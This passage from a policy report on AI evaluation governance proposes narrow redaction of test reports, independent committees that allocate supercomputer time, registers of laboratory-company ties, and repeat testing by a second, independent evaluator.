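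**Narrow redaction.** The contract should list the kinds of information the developer or the government can remove, and the report should mark every removal. Officials could withhold the details of a weapons test but not the overall conclusion, such as whether the model gave useful help. At AAL-3, an oversight body also receives the unredacted report. For a classified test, that body could be a congressional committee or a panel of cleared experts from outside the agency that ran the test. It could tell the public if it thought a removal was unjustified, which would deter officials from hiding a finding just because it was embarrassing.

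A separate committee should decide which evaluators may use the machine, and its members should not work for the developer, for an agency that buys the developer's models or for the laboratory's own AI projects. Members with such ties could favour friendly evaluators without changing any results. The assurance levels do not deal with machine time, but AAL-2 calls for stronger independence than a laboratory director acting alone could offer.

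A committee could approve a pool of evaluators once a year and assign them to models by lot, since meeting for every new model would be too slow. The host should also need the committee's approval to cut off an evaluator during a test, except in a security emergency.

**Disclosure of partnerships.** Financial rules alone would miss most of the ties between laboratories and AI companies. Rules in some other fields treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Microsoft's contribution to the Genesis Mission is far below those thresholds. The use of o3 at Los Alamos might not count at all, because the concern there is the laboratory's dependence on the model rather than payments from OpenAI.

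The host should therefore publish a register of its ties to companies, including money, free credits, the models its staff use, joint research and jointly designed machines. It should also list the government's contracts with the developer and any legal disputes between them. At AAL-2 this would add to the rules on auditors' income and contracts. Readers could use the register to see which findings most need a second opinion, though disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest.

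A second evaluator should repeat the most important tests, using the same version of the model and a full record of the method. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing or suppressing a serious problem. If they fail independently, the chance that both do is 4%. The second evaluator helps much less if one agency can silence both. If half of the 20% comes from that agency's pressure, the chance that both fail is about 11%.

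AAL-4 requires several teams with "no shared dependencies", but two groups that use the same supercomputer share its operator, its owner and perhaps its faults. An evaluator in another country would be a better check on the first group, but US export controls could prevent the model's weights from leaving the United States. The second group could instead query the model on the developer's own servers. The company controls those servers and the state controls the supercomputer, so anyone who wanted to hide a problem would have to interfere with both.
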